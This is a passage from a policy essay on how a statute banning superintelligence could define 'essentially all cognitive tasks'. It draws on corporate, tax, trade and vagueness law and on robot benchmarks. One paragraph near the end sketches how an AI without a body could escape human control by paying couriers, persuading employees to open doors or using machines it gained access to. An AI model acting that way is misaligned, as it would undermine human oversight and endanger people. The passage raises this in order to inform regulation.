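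A rule that counts domains hides the weakness even more. The "most domains" threshold was already met by year 3, when the system could not win any task in the tenth domain. The Sanders–Casar release of 23 September uses "most domains", which on this list would ban the system at least four years before a 95% rule would.

### Toner's argument about timing

The spread of dates in the last column is the problem Toner described for AGI. If progress were smooth, systems would meet all the definitions at roughly the same time, but because it is jagged, there could be long gaps between when they meet one definition and when they meet another.

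Her evidence is that this has already happened. Serious people claimed that AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and again in February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. Axios has since reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

With the 200-task list, two observers who had identical test results in year 5 could reach opposite conclusions if one counted tasks and the other counted hours. People making these claims could also disagree about what the models can do, as well as about what AGI means, but they don't have to disagree about the facts.

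Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. Pointing at the cloud from far away is useful, because everyone looks in roughly the same direction. Today's systems are inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others', so pointing no longer helps. She thinks "superintelligence" is still far enough away to be useful as a rough direction. That may be true in a public debate or an open letter, but a statute's wording is tested only when a developer has a system that might qualify. By then, by her reasoning, the word will be as ambiguous as "AGI" is now.

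She advises naming the specific milestone that someone expects to change things, such as fully automated AI research, AI that adapts as well as people do, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

### The argument that the threshold never triggers

Critics of an all-tasks threshold can go further and argue that no system will ever cross it, so a ban based on it would never apply. In their view, there will always be some task that AI can't do, and one failure is enough to fall short of "all". They can add that "essentially" doesn't help, because the word doesn't specify how many exceptions are allowed.

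The claim that there will always be some task at which AI does not surpass people could mean that AI will never surpass them at one particular task, like the last task on the list of 200. Continued unevenness in AI capabilities does not establish this, because an uneven system can still be better than people at everything. Some examples are more certain, such as tasks people already do perfectly, but drafters could remove those from the list.

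The claim is more plausible if it means that there will always be some task, though not always the same one, at which AI is behind. Goldfeder and colleagues object to OpenAI's definition of AGI partly because anyone applying it would have to test systems on "an ever growing set of tasks". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the view of François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, that AGI will have arrived when it is "outright impossible" to create tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. The Institute for Law & AI warns of a psychological version of the problem, in which people may always think of "real AGI" as just around the corner and rarely as a product already on sale.

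Suppose a system outperforms people at all 200 tasks, but people think of five new ones every year, and AI takes three years to surpass people at each. People will then always be ahead at about 15 tasks, so the system will never meet a threshold of "all" tasks, even though AI surpasses people at each task eventually.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a mathematical argument, but it supports the critics less than it may seem to. The "No Free Lunch" theorem shows that no single learning method works best on every possible problem, so they conclude that nobody can build a system that is strong at everything computable. An all-tasks threshold, however, compares AI with people, who are subject to the same limit. Goldfeder and colleagues stress how narrow human ability is, noting that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is poor at chess by the standard of a modern computer.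 If people are specialists at a limited set of things, a machine has fewer things to beat them at, which makes the threshold easier to cross.

A single failure is enough to show that "all" has not been met, because the latest crossing time determines the date in the first formula.

The argument's weak step is how it treats "essentially". The argument works only if the word has no effect, because otherwise a single failure would not be enough to keep a system below the threshold. But the word can have an effect without setting a number, since vague words can have clear cases. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar point about "the environment", whose boundaries are uncertain even though environmental policy is a meaningful category. On the list of 200, a system with one failure left in year 10 is a clear case of "essentially all" unless that failure is something very important.

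The argument does support a worry about delay. A developer facing prosecution under such a ban would argue in year 5 that 16 failures were too many for the ban to apply, and in year 8 that seven were, and might well win both times. The ban would eventually apply, but perhaps only once the case was beyond dispute, which on this list could be seven years after the system had overtaken people at nine-tenths of the tasks.

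### Setting a tolerance

The law could state the tolerance as a percentage. AI would meet any threshold up to 99.5% on the list of 200 tasks by year 10. A percentage also works if the list keeps growing. After ten years of adding five tasks a year, the list would have 250 tasks and AI would be behind at about 15 of them, or 6%. AI would then meet a 90% threshold but would still never meet a threshold of "all". Courts and tax authorities already attach percentages to phrases such as "substantially all".

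An arbitrary limit can still be workable, so in one sense critics will be making a weak objection when they say that any number is arbitrary. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is arbitrary, since 69 or 71 would do nearly as well, but it works because a driver's speed is a definite quantity that the police can measure.

A much stronger objection would be that the quantity itself isn't definite. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no exact meaning because there is "no canonical distribution of tasks" and no agreed way of combining abilities into one score. The same applies to a percentage of tasks. The system in year 5 is at 92% by count and 70% by working time, and it would be at 99.5% by count if its 16 failures were merged into one task. No fact about the system settles which of these is its real score. A legislature that chose 95% would therefore have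 decided very little until it had also chosen the task list and the weights.

Weighting tasks by working time does not guarantee that a threshold will trigger, either. If the one task the system never wins took up 12% of working time, the system could reach at most 88%, short of a 90% threshold. That might be the right result, since a task that takes up about an eighth of working time is hardly a trivial exception. But a weighted tolerance lets the threshold trigger only if the tasks the system never wins take up a small enough share of working time.

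Even an exact, measurable threshold can go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI describes how the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that the government had to update the figure six times within a decade. A task-based threshold would need updates to both its number and its list of tasks.

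A precise rule also lets people stop just short of breaking it. The Outer Space Treaty banned countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could put nuclear weapons in space without technically placing them in orbit. A developer whose model scored 94.5% under a 95% rule would be in a similar position. "Essentially all" sets no exact number, which may be a reason to keep it, but it also gives honest developers no clear limit.

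The hardest problem for a ban on development is that none of these formulas can show when AI crosses the threshold until someone has built and tested the system that crosses it. The Institute for Law & AI reports a proposal that a good regulatory definition should let people assess a model before anyone deploys it, and ideally before anyone builds it. Legislators could allow for this by setting the number low, so that 90% acts as a warning for 95%. On the list of 200, that would give them four years, but with faster progress the same five points might give them only a few weeks.

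The philosopher Toby Ord would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence to a temporary pause, but according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he does not yet know exactly what the moratorium should prohibit. One of his options is a ceiling on capability, which would raise all these counting problems. He also suggests limiting how much capability may increase in a year, or how much computing power developers may devote to AI systems that do AI research. That last limit would not require counting the tasks at which people still outperform AI.

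## "Substantially all" and similar phrases in existing law

American statutes and trade treaties have used phrases such as "substantially all" for decades, mostly without giving a number. Judges and officials have had to decide how many exceptions the phrases allow, as a court would have to with "essentially all cognitive tasks". They rarely let one trivial exception stop a rule from applying, but they have no agreed way of counting exceptions.

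### Company sales in Delaware

Section 271 of the company law of Delaware, the legal home of many of the largest American companies, requires a stockholder vote before a company sells "all or substantially all" of its assets. Until 1967 the equivalent rule did not include "substantially", but lawyers already read "all" as "substantially all", because otherwise a company could avoid the vote by keeping a little property it did not need. The legislature then added the word to confirm that reading. So an American court might overlook a trivial failure by an AI system even if a ban covered only systems that can do "all" cognitive tasks, although judges tend to read criminal laws more strictly than company laws.

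The usual test for "substantially all" comes from *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc.* (Quillen, 1974), a Delaware Court of Chancery case. Signal had expanded from oil into trucks and aerospace. In December 1973 its directors agreed to sell the oil business for more than $480 million without a stockholder vote, and a stockholder sued. The court held that stockholders must approve a sale if the assets are "quantitatively vital to the operation of the corporation" and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose.

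The oil business made up about 26% of Signal's assets and 41% of its net worth, but brought in only about 15% of its revenue and earnings. Even by the much higher estimate of the stockholder's expert, it was worth less than half of the company. Signal had also been buying and selling whole businesses for years. Quillen decided that selling the oil business was not a sale of substantially all of Signal's assets. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's own decision, *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc.* (1974), he still blocked the sale temporarily because of the separate question of whether the price was too low, on condition that the stockholder put up $25 million in security.

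In *Katz v. Bregman*, Marvel (1981) reached the opposite result for Plant Industries, which wanted to sell its Canadian subsidiary, a maker of steel drums. The subsidiary accounted for 51% of the company's remaining assets. In 1980 it made a $5.3 million profit while the American businesses lost $4.5 million. Plant planned to make plastic drums instead, which Marvel called a radical departure from its successful line of business. He barred the sale without stockholder approval.

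Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, decided in 2004, concerned a company that sold London's Telegraph newspapers for $1.2 billion but kept the Chicago Sun-Times and other titles. Its controlling stockholder, a company run by Conrad Black, demanded a stockholder vote. The judge, Leo Strine, thought that earlier courts had strayed from the statute's wording, so he started with a dictionary. He concluded that a fair equivalent of "substantially all" was "essentially everything", and one dictionary he cited gave "essentially" as a synonym for "substantially". The Statement on Superintelligence therefore uses a phrase very close to one that Delaware judges have interpreted for half a century.

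Strine was willing to assume that the Telegraph group was the company's most valuable asset, but he refused to require a vote. The Chicago group was profitable and worth nearly as much, so the Telegraph group could not be "substantially all" of the company, which he read as essentially everything. Black's side also argued that the Telegraph was special because its owner could "have dinner with the Queen". Strine replied that the test concerned economic value to investors, not prestige.

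| Case | What the company was selling | Share of assets | Share of revenue | Share of earnings | Substantially all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gimbel, 1974 | Oil and gas business | 26% | About 15% | About 15% | No |
| Katz, 1981 | Canadian steel-drum business | 51% | 44.9% | 52.4% | Yes |
| Hollinger, 2004 | Telegraph newspapers | 56–57% by bids, 35.7% by book value | 49.0% | 57.4% | No |

Based on the bids, the Telegraph made up a larger share of its company's assets than the steel-drum business did, yet only the drum sale needed a vote. This was largely because Plant would have kept businesses that were losing money, while Hollinger International would have kept profitable newspapers. Strine also regarded Katz as an outlier, the only case in which a Delaware court had found less than 60% of a company's value to be substantially all of it.

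The earnings column shows that a part's share of a company can be unclear even when measured in money. In 2003 the Telegraph group earned 57.4% of Hollinger International's operating total and the Chicago group earned 79.4%. These add up to well over 100% because other parts of the company made losses.

Delaware's statute provides no "bright line test" or formula for "substantially all", according to *What Constitutes a Sale of “All or Substantially All”* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The article describes a case in which a stockholder of the cybersecurity company Mandiant claimed that directors should have held a stockholder vote before selling its FireEye business. The court dismissed the claim. *Delaware Chancery Court Clarifies What Constitutes a Sale of “Substantially All” Assets*, by the law firm Sidley, concludes that a company may sell even its "crown jewel"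 without a vote if its historic line of business stays largely intact.

### Percentages in tax law

American tax officials have been more willing to use numbers. Some company mergers are tax-free only if the buyer acquires "substantially all" of the other company's property. In Revenue Procedure 77-37, issued in 1977, the Internal Revenue Service said it would treat this requirement as satisfied if the transfer included, by value, at least 90% of the company's net assets and at least 70% of its gross assets. Gross assets are everything the company owns, and net assets are what remains after subtracting its debts.

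Suppose a company owns assets worth $100 million and owes $40 million, so its net assets are $60 million. The 90% test requires it to transfer at least $54 million and the 70% test at least $70 million, so it must transfer at least $70 million to meet both. If it owes only $10 million, 90% of its net assets is $81 million, so it must transfer at least that much.

The guideline also counts certain payments to shareholders shortly before the merger as property the company still held. Otherwise a company could pay out the assets it did not want to transfer, then transfer nearly everything that remained. An AI threshold would need similar protection against developers persuading officials to drop tasks that count against them from the list just before a test.

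The 90% and 70% figures are conditions for getting an advance ruling from the IRS, not a definition that binds courts. In an earlier ruling, the IRS accepted a transfer in which a steel business gave up all its plant and equipment and 97% of its inventory, but kept its cash and the money customers owed it. The kept assets were worth roughly as much as the company's debts, which it was going to pay. The IRS said that whether a transfer covered "substantially all" of a company's assets depended on what the company kept, why it kept it and how much, not on any particular percentage.

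Whether a company has transferred "substantially all" of its assets can depend on whether the share is measured against gross or net assets. In a 1936 case before the Board of Tax Appeals, a company had transferred assets with a book value of about $133,000 and kept about $52,000 to pay debts of about $46,000. The tax authority argued that 71% of gross assets was not substantially all, but the company had transferred about 96% of its net assets. The Board accepted the transfer without deciding which measure the phrase required. In 1975 the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 75-24* clarified that another 90% test, for a different kind of reorganisation, used gross assets.

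The research tax credit requires "substantially all" of a company's research activities on a product to be part of a process of experimentation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, which is binding, sets the minimum at 80%. The company can measure the share by cost or on another reasonable basis, as long as it does so consistently. In one of the regulation's examples, a carmaker redesigns a bonnet to save fuel. Experimentation makes up 85% of the work, so the whole project can qualify, including the other 15% if it meets the remaining conditions.

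The 80% is a fraction, and the regulation describes both parts of it:

share = research activities that are part of experimentation / all research activities on that product

In Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner (March 2023), a federal appeals court considered what belongs in each part. The company's shipbuilding subsidiary had claimed the credit for 11 new vessels. The court decided that the wages of employees who supported or supervised the research, but did not carry out experiments themselves, could count as experimentation, according to Miller Canfield's *Seventh Circuit Decision Complicates Documentation of Research Activities for Tax Credit Purposes* (2023).

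How supervision and support hours are counted can determine whether a project passes. A hypothetical project has 70 hours of experiments, 15 hours of supervision and support, and 15 hours of other research. If supervision and support count only in the denominator, the share is 70%, and the project fails. If they count in neither the numerator nor the denominator, the share is 70 out of 85, or 82%. If they count in both, it is 85%. The project passes in both of these cases.

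The company won the argument about which expenses counted but still lost the case. It had relied on arbitrary estimates and the newness of the ships, and had no "principled way" to work out the share, according to the summary in Justia's *Little Sandy Coal Co., Inc v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023). DLA Piper's *What's Enough?* (2023) explains that a company claiming the credit must show that it qualifies. In a prosecution under an AI ban, the government would have the burden of proof, so the developer would benefit if nobody could show a principled way to calculate a system's share of cognitive tasks.

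### Origin labels and trade agreements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, allows a company to label a product "Made in USA" without qualification only if "all or virtually all" of it comes from the United States. In 1997 the FTC considered a looser "substantially all" standard, under which 75% American content could have been enough, but abandoned it. Its policy statement allows no more than negligible foreign content. Officials consider the American share of manufacturing costs, how far removed the foreign material is from the finished product, and how important the foreign part is.

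In the FTC's examples, a barbecue grill with imported knobs and tubing can carry the "Made in USA" label because those parts are cheap and unimportant. A table lamp with an imported base can't, because the base is a significant part of the lamp even though it makes up only a small share of the cost. California sets numerical limits for the same kind of claim. It generally allows foreign parts worth up to 5% of the product's wholesale value, or 10% if the maker cannot obtain them in the United States.

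World trade law requires members of a customs union to remove restrictions on "substantially all the trade" between them. In Turkey–Textiles, decided in 1999, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) considered quotas that Turkey had placed on Indian textiles after forming a customs union with the European Union. Turkey argued that the EU would otherwise have excluded Turkish textiles from the union. Textiles made up about 40% of Turkey's exports to the EU, so excluding them might have left the union short of the "substantially all" requirement.

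The Appellate Body ruled against Turkey. It said that certificates of origin would have let the EU distinguish Turkish textiles from Indian ones, so there was no need to exclude the Turkish ones. It therefore did not have to decide whether 60% would have been enough. It said that "substantially all" the trade was less than all of it but "considerably more than merely some", and that WTO members had never agreed on a more precise definition.

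Australia had suggested defining "substantially all the trade" as 95% of tariff lines, the product categories on which countries charge duties. But a country could meet that rule while excluding the few categories that make up most of its trade. Similarly, an AI system could do 95% of cognitive tasks but not the few that take up most working time. A WTO understanding states that a trade agreement contributes less to world trade if it excludes any "major sector", so both the number of exceptions and the sectors they cover matter.

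### Three methods on the 200-task list

Courts and agencies have interpreted these phrases by setting a fixed percentage, by testing what is vital, or by weighing amount and importance case by case. On the 200-task list, the 16 tasks the system still fails in year 5 are all in the tenth domain and take up 30% of working time.

| Method | Rule applied to the list | Position in year 5 | First triggers |
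|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage | 80% of tasks | 92%, so covered | Year 3 or earlier |
| Fixed percentage | 80% of working time | 70%, so not covered | Year 7 |
| Fixed percentage | 80% of tasks in every domain | 20% in the weakest, so not covered | Year 9 |
| Two fixed percentages | 90% of tasks and 70% of working time | 92% and 70%, so covered | Year 5 |
| What is vital | No vital ability is missing | Depends on the tenth domain | Year 3, later or never |
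| Case-by-case mix | Remaining failures are negligible in amount and importance | Probably not covered | Probably between years 8 and 10 |

The three versions of the 80% rule trigger at least six years apart. The version that applies to each domain separately follows the research credit, which companies must calculate product by product. Under the credit's "shrinking-back" rule, if a whole product fails the test, the company can apply the test to the largest part that might pass, then to smaller parts. This is sensible for a subsidy, because a company still gets credit for the part that was real research. A ban that worked this way would cover a chess program, because it is superhuman in one small part of cognition.

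The two-percentage rule takes its structure from Revenue Procedure 77-37, although a task list has no equivalent of debt. The advantage of requiring both percentages is that a system can't qualify by succeeding at many small tasks while failing at the work that takes up most of people's time. The rule is only just met in year 5, and it would not be met if the 16 tasks took up 31% of working time.

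A court can judge what is vital only in relation to a purpose. Quillen could tell what kind of company Signal was from its history and accounts, but a court applying an AI ban would have to find the purpose in the law. If the purpose is to stop AI from escaping human control and the tenth domain is negotiation, an inability to persuade or bargain with people could matter a great deal, and the ban might not apply for years. If the tenth domain is word puzzles instead, the court could disregard it in year 3. If the ban is meant to protect jobs, 30% of working time would matter whatever the domain was.

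Delaware's judges also look at what the seller keeps, which on this list means the tasks at which people are still ahead. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many American states follow, a company certainly keeps a significant business if that business has at least 25% of the company's assets and at least 25% of either its revenue or its pre-tax income. Measured by working time alone, people would meet the 25% threshold in year 5, with 30%, but not in year 6, when the 13 remaining tasks would take up about 24%.

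Under the FTC's approach, a developer could argue in year 5 that the tasks its system fails are far from negligible because they take up 30% of working time, and would probably win. In year 8 the seven tasks it still fails take up about 13%, and a lawyer could not say with any confidence whether the system was legal. By year 10 the last task it fails takes up less than 2%, so that task would matter only if it were small but important, like the base of the lamp.

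### Prison terms and vague words

A wrong answer under any of these rules costs money or delays a sale, while the Sanders–Casar bill has prison terms of up to 20 years. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a court can strike down a criminal law as "void for vagueness" if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits or if it invites arbitrary enforcement.

The leading modern case is Johnson v. United States (2015). Federal law raised the sentence for illegal gun possession from a maximum of ten years to a minimum of fifteen for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Violent felonies included crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges applied this phrase to the ordinary version of a crime, not to what the defendant had done. Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions included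 possession of a short-barrelled shotgun, so a court had to imagine how people ordinarily commit that offence and estimate its risk.

The Supreme Court struck the clause down because it was unclear how to estimate the risk of an ordinary offence and how much risk was enough. The Court said that these two uncertainties together made the clause too unpredictable. It had tried to interpret the clause in four earlier cases without finding a consistent test.

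The phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks" leaves the same two questions open: how to measure a system's share of the tasks, and how large a share is enough. The Court in Johnson also rejected the idea that a vague law is constitutional merely because some conduct clearly falls within it, which weakens the defence that vague words can have clear cases. On the 200-task list, almost everyone would agree that the system qualifies in year 10, but that alone would not make the law constitutional.

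The best reply is in the same judgment, where the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, because people often have to judge matters of degree correctly or face punishment. A jury in an AI case would consider an actual system and its test results, not an imagined ordinary one. Federal law already imposes at least 20 years in prison for running a drug enterprise that brings in "substantial income or resources", and appeals courts have rejected claims that this phrase is too vague.

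This reply is convincing for the words "essentially all" but less so for "cognitive tasks". A jury deciding whether a drug dealer's income is substantial starts with a sum of money. But an AI system's share of cognitive tasks depends on a list of tasks and weights for them, which the law has not supplied. If a law or regulation fixed the list and weights in advance, the remaining question would be one of degree, much like "substantial income", and a court would probably accept it.

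The sponsors' description of the American bill uses the phrase "most domains", which is clearer than "essentially all" because a system would need six domains out of ten. But the description does not name the domains, so a prosecutor might be able to change the result by combining or dividing them after the event. Replacing "essentially all" with "most" would therefore clarify the quantifier but leave the more serious problem, which is that the domains are undefined.

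Legislators have other ways to reduce the risk. In Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), the Supreme Court said that vagueness is less serious when a law punishes only people who knew what they were doing, and when a business can ask officials what the rules mean. The new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence that the bill proposes could give rulings in advance, as the IRS does for mergers. But if the ban required knowledge, a developer who honestly expected a model to fall short would be innocent even if it turned out to be superhuman, and the ban is supposed to prevent that system from existing.

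A court could also uphold a vague threshold but read it so narrowly that it has little effect. Under the rule of lenity, judges resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour if the usual methods of interpretation have not settled it. The reading of "essentially all" that most favours the defendant is close to "all", so a system might cross the threshold only when it failed at no more than one or two trivial tasks. If a court did strike down the comparison with human ability, it might leave in force the bill's separate definition, which concerns destroying or disempowering humanity.

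If the British bill became law, courts could not strike it down, but they could declare it incompatible with human rights, including the right not to be punished under an unclear law. The bill has no threshold based on the number of tasks an AI can do, so any dispute about vagueness would concern phrases such as "serious damage".

### Assets have prices and tasks do not

Company and tax cases are an imperfect guide to an AI threshold because assets have prices. A court can add the value of a newspaper to the value of a printing press, using bids, accounts and expert valuations. These methods can produce different figures, as they did over the Telegraph, but they all measure value in money. Nobody buys and sells the ability to write a sonnet or plan a journey, so these abilities have no market prices to compare.

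Wages or working time are probably the best available substitutes for prices. But they cover only paid work unless someone also measures what people do at home, and AI changes both wages and working time. If people stopped doing the 184 tasks that the system does better in year 5, the other 16 would take up all their working time. The system's share, measured by the hours people then worked, would fall from 70% to zero without any change in its abilities. To avoid this, drafters would have to fix the weights at a date before AI had much effect on people's work, and those weights would become less relevant every year.

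Corporate directors also have better information before they act than AI developers do. Signal's directors knew what the company owned and could have asked the stockholders to vote before completing the sale. A developer may not know which tasks a system will do better than humans until training is over.

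## "Cognitive": the boundary with physical tasks

The Statement on Superintelligence counts only cognitive tasks, but much work mixes thought with movement. Robots are still much worse than people at most of that work, so where the boundary is drawn could change when a system crosses the threshold by years. Toner quotes Ajeya Cotra complaining about both "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks".

### How existing definitions draw the line

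Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) define cognitive tasks as non-physical ones in *Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels. They note that researchers disagree about whether AGI needs a robot body, and that AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind its non-physical ones. In their view, physical ability makes a system more general, but a system can be an AGI without it. They require an AGI to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a person for help.

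Other definitions include tasks that would need a robot. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for recognising AGI, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. This is a variant of Steve Wozniak's "Coffee Test", in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home.

OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" and makes no exception for physical work. Morris and colleagues doubted that the company meant to include robotics, because it had closed its robotics division in 2021. That evidence is weaker now. *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company is recruiting for robotics again. Its job listings presented "general-purpose robots" as a way to make progress towards AGI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team*.

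METR uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. It treats robots that can do virtually all physical tasks as a possible result of AGI, especially if AI takes over robotics research.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a definition that excludes physical work in two ways. It covers only occupations that are "primarily non-physical", and within those occupations it counts only economically useful non-physical tasks. To meet the definition, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of those tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition would include architects, though it might not count their site visits. It would probably exclude surgeons, including the diagnosis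 and planning they do at a desk.

Psychological definitions of cognition still include some physical abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "its actuators or sensors", but their tests of mental speed include reaction times and moving a mouse pointer accurately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It divides cognition into ten faculties, one of which, the ability to produce outputs, includes controlling a body or a robot. It leaves out the details of touch and smell because nobody knows how much these matter for intelligence. Three of its contributors also worked on the 2023 scale, which treated physical tasks as optional.

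### Three tests for mixed tasks

The word "non-physical" doesn't settle how to classify a task that is partly physical. Drafters could use one of three tests.

Under the no-movement test, a task is cognitive if a person can complete it without bodily action, apart from the movement needed to take in and give information. The exception is needed because even writing an essay or answering a question takes some movement.

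Under the remote-worker test, a task is cognitive if a person could do all of it from somewhere else through a computer, using a screen, a camera, a microphone and any controls that plug in. Mollick's definition of AGI, which covers intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, is close to this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar threshold among those it describes, the ability to automate almost all remote cognitive work. The test suits AI well because a model in a data centre, much like a remote employee, has a network connection but cannot directly handle objects at the work site.

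Under the decision test, a task counts as cognitive if the hard part is deciding what to do rather than moving. One way to apply the test is to imagine a beginner who receives perfect instructions at every moment. If the beginner would then do about as well as an expert, the hard part is deciding. Burnell and colleagues similarly treat carrying out an action as at least partly separate from choosing it.

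| Task | No-movement test | Remote-worker test | Decision test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an operation | Cognitive | Cognitive | Cognitive |
| Performing the operation | Physical | Cognitive only with a surgical robot | Physical |
| Driving a vehicle remotely | Physical | Cognitive | Cognitive |
| Piloting a drone by hand | Physical | Cognitive | Depends on the flight |
| Directing a laboratory technician | Cognitive | Cognitive | Cognitive |
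| Reading a patient's mood in the room | Cognitive | Physical | Cognitive |
| Repairing an engine by video call | Cognitive for the adviser | Cognitive for the adviser | Depends on the fault |

The three tests give the same answer only for planning an operation and directing a technician. Performing an operation usually counts as physical, since a beginner who knew exactly where to cut would still cut badly. But in 2001, surgeons in New York used a remote-controlled robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Under the remote-worker test, that operation would be cognitive, but the same operation would be physical in a hospital without the robot.

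The remote-worker test gives an equally odd result for driving, which counts as cognitive when the driver is at a desk but physical when the driver is in the car. The decision test classifies both as cognitive, because most adults learn to turn a wheel in a few lessons and the hard part is noticing hazards. But drivers also have to react quickly, and Burnell and colleagues consider speed only partly cognitive, because it also depends on hardware and network connections.

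A drone pilot surveying a field mostly has to decide where to fly. A pilot racing through narrow gaps needs very good hand control, and a beginner would crash even with perfect instructions. If a pilot instead types in a route and the drone follows it, the task is cognitive even under the no-movement test.

Judging a patient's mood shows the opposite pattern to driving. It passes the no-movement test because the doctor only watches and listens, and Burnell and colleagues include social understanding among their ten faculties. But the task as described happens in the room, where a doctor may notice a tremor or the smell of alcohol that a camera would miss, so a remote worker can't do all of it. Each test therefore includes some tasks that the other excludes.

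In the engine example, the result depends on whether the task belongs to the adviser, who only talks, or the owner, who does the physical work. If a remote worker may direct someone else's hands, the remote-worker test covers nearly all physical work, including an operation that a specialist guides by telephone. Drafters would need to specify that the cognitive task is giving the advice. The result of the decision test also depends on what is wrong with the engine. Finding an electrical fault is mostly diagnosis, but freeing a seized bolt without snapping it takes manual skill.

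Better robots will also let remote workers do more physical tasks. 1X, which makes the home robot NEO, offers owners remote supervision by human experts for unfamiliar or complicated jobs, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Once a person at a desk can fold laundry through a robot, folding laundry would count as cognitive under the remote-worker test. Drafters could prevent this by limiting the test to work done with an ordinary keyboard, mouse, camera and microphone.

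### Robot control in late 2026

Language models can now get a robot across a room, but they are poor at picking things up. On 25 November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis released a benchmark of ten household and industrial tasks, in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each task before Artificial Analysis changed the room and lighting.

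OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, including partial credit, and fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But none put any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The robot got boxes onto shelves only by pressing them between its palms, without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, even though they had information that it was fragile.

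Some of the difficulty comes from the software between the model and the robot. Another group, Robocurve, had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with new controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its tools. If tests were done that way, a software update could move a system past a threshold that included physical tasks.

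Models built specifically for robots are doing better at housework. In September the robot maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels in 30 homes its robots had never entered, though they had practised the tasks elsewhere. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A version without prior training on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. Only fully completed tasks counted as successes, so this is a stricter measure than Astra's 71 points. The results come from Figure itself, which cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

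Astra and Helix each have strengths the other hasn't shown, so neither is close to a threshold that covers both desk work and housework.

### What the boundary changes

If "cognitive" is defined narrowly, an AI could cross the threshold without a robot, but under a wide definition it might not cross until robots are capable enough.

Suppose drafters add 50 physical tasks to the earlier list of 200. In year 10 the system outperforms people at 199 of the original tasks and 10 of the new ones, or 209 of 250 (about 84%). A 95% rule would require 238, so the system would need to outperform people at 29 more tasks, at least 28 of them physical. On the original list, it passed 95% in year 7.

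Forecasts give little idea of how long the extra wait would be. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects its non-physical version of AGI by 2050, if it arrives before 2100. Sarma and colleagues, in a report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, which is three years earlier for what sounds like a much harder goal. The surveys asked different people in different years and used different standards, so the gap probably reflects those differences more than expectations about robots.

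The same 2023 survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap between its two answers can't be read as the time robots need, because both questions cover physical work. Full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, and the wording of such questions can change the answers a great deal. Forecasters also revise their estimates quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus has shrunk from about 50 years to about five, even for definitions that include robotics.

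An AI without a body could already affect the physical world through people. It could pay a courier, persuade an employee to open a door or direct a laboratory technician, and writing the messages to do so would be cognitive under all three tests. It could also act through any machines it gained access to. About five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, according to Market Business News, though many only repeat fixed routines. So if a ban is meant to keep AI under human control, it would make little sense to wait until robots can do household chores. A wide boundary that includes physical tasks is easier to defend if the aim is to protect jobs, since many people do physical work.

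The boundary would also affect arguments in court. A developer would want physical tasks to count as cognitive, because every task its system failed would help keep the system below the threshold, while prosecutors would want to exclude them. If the law left it unclear whether remote driving is cognitive and the system drove badly, a judge who resolved the doubt in the defendant's favour might rule that driving counts.

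### The objection from embodied cognition

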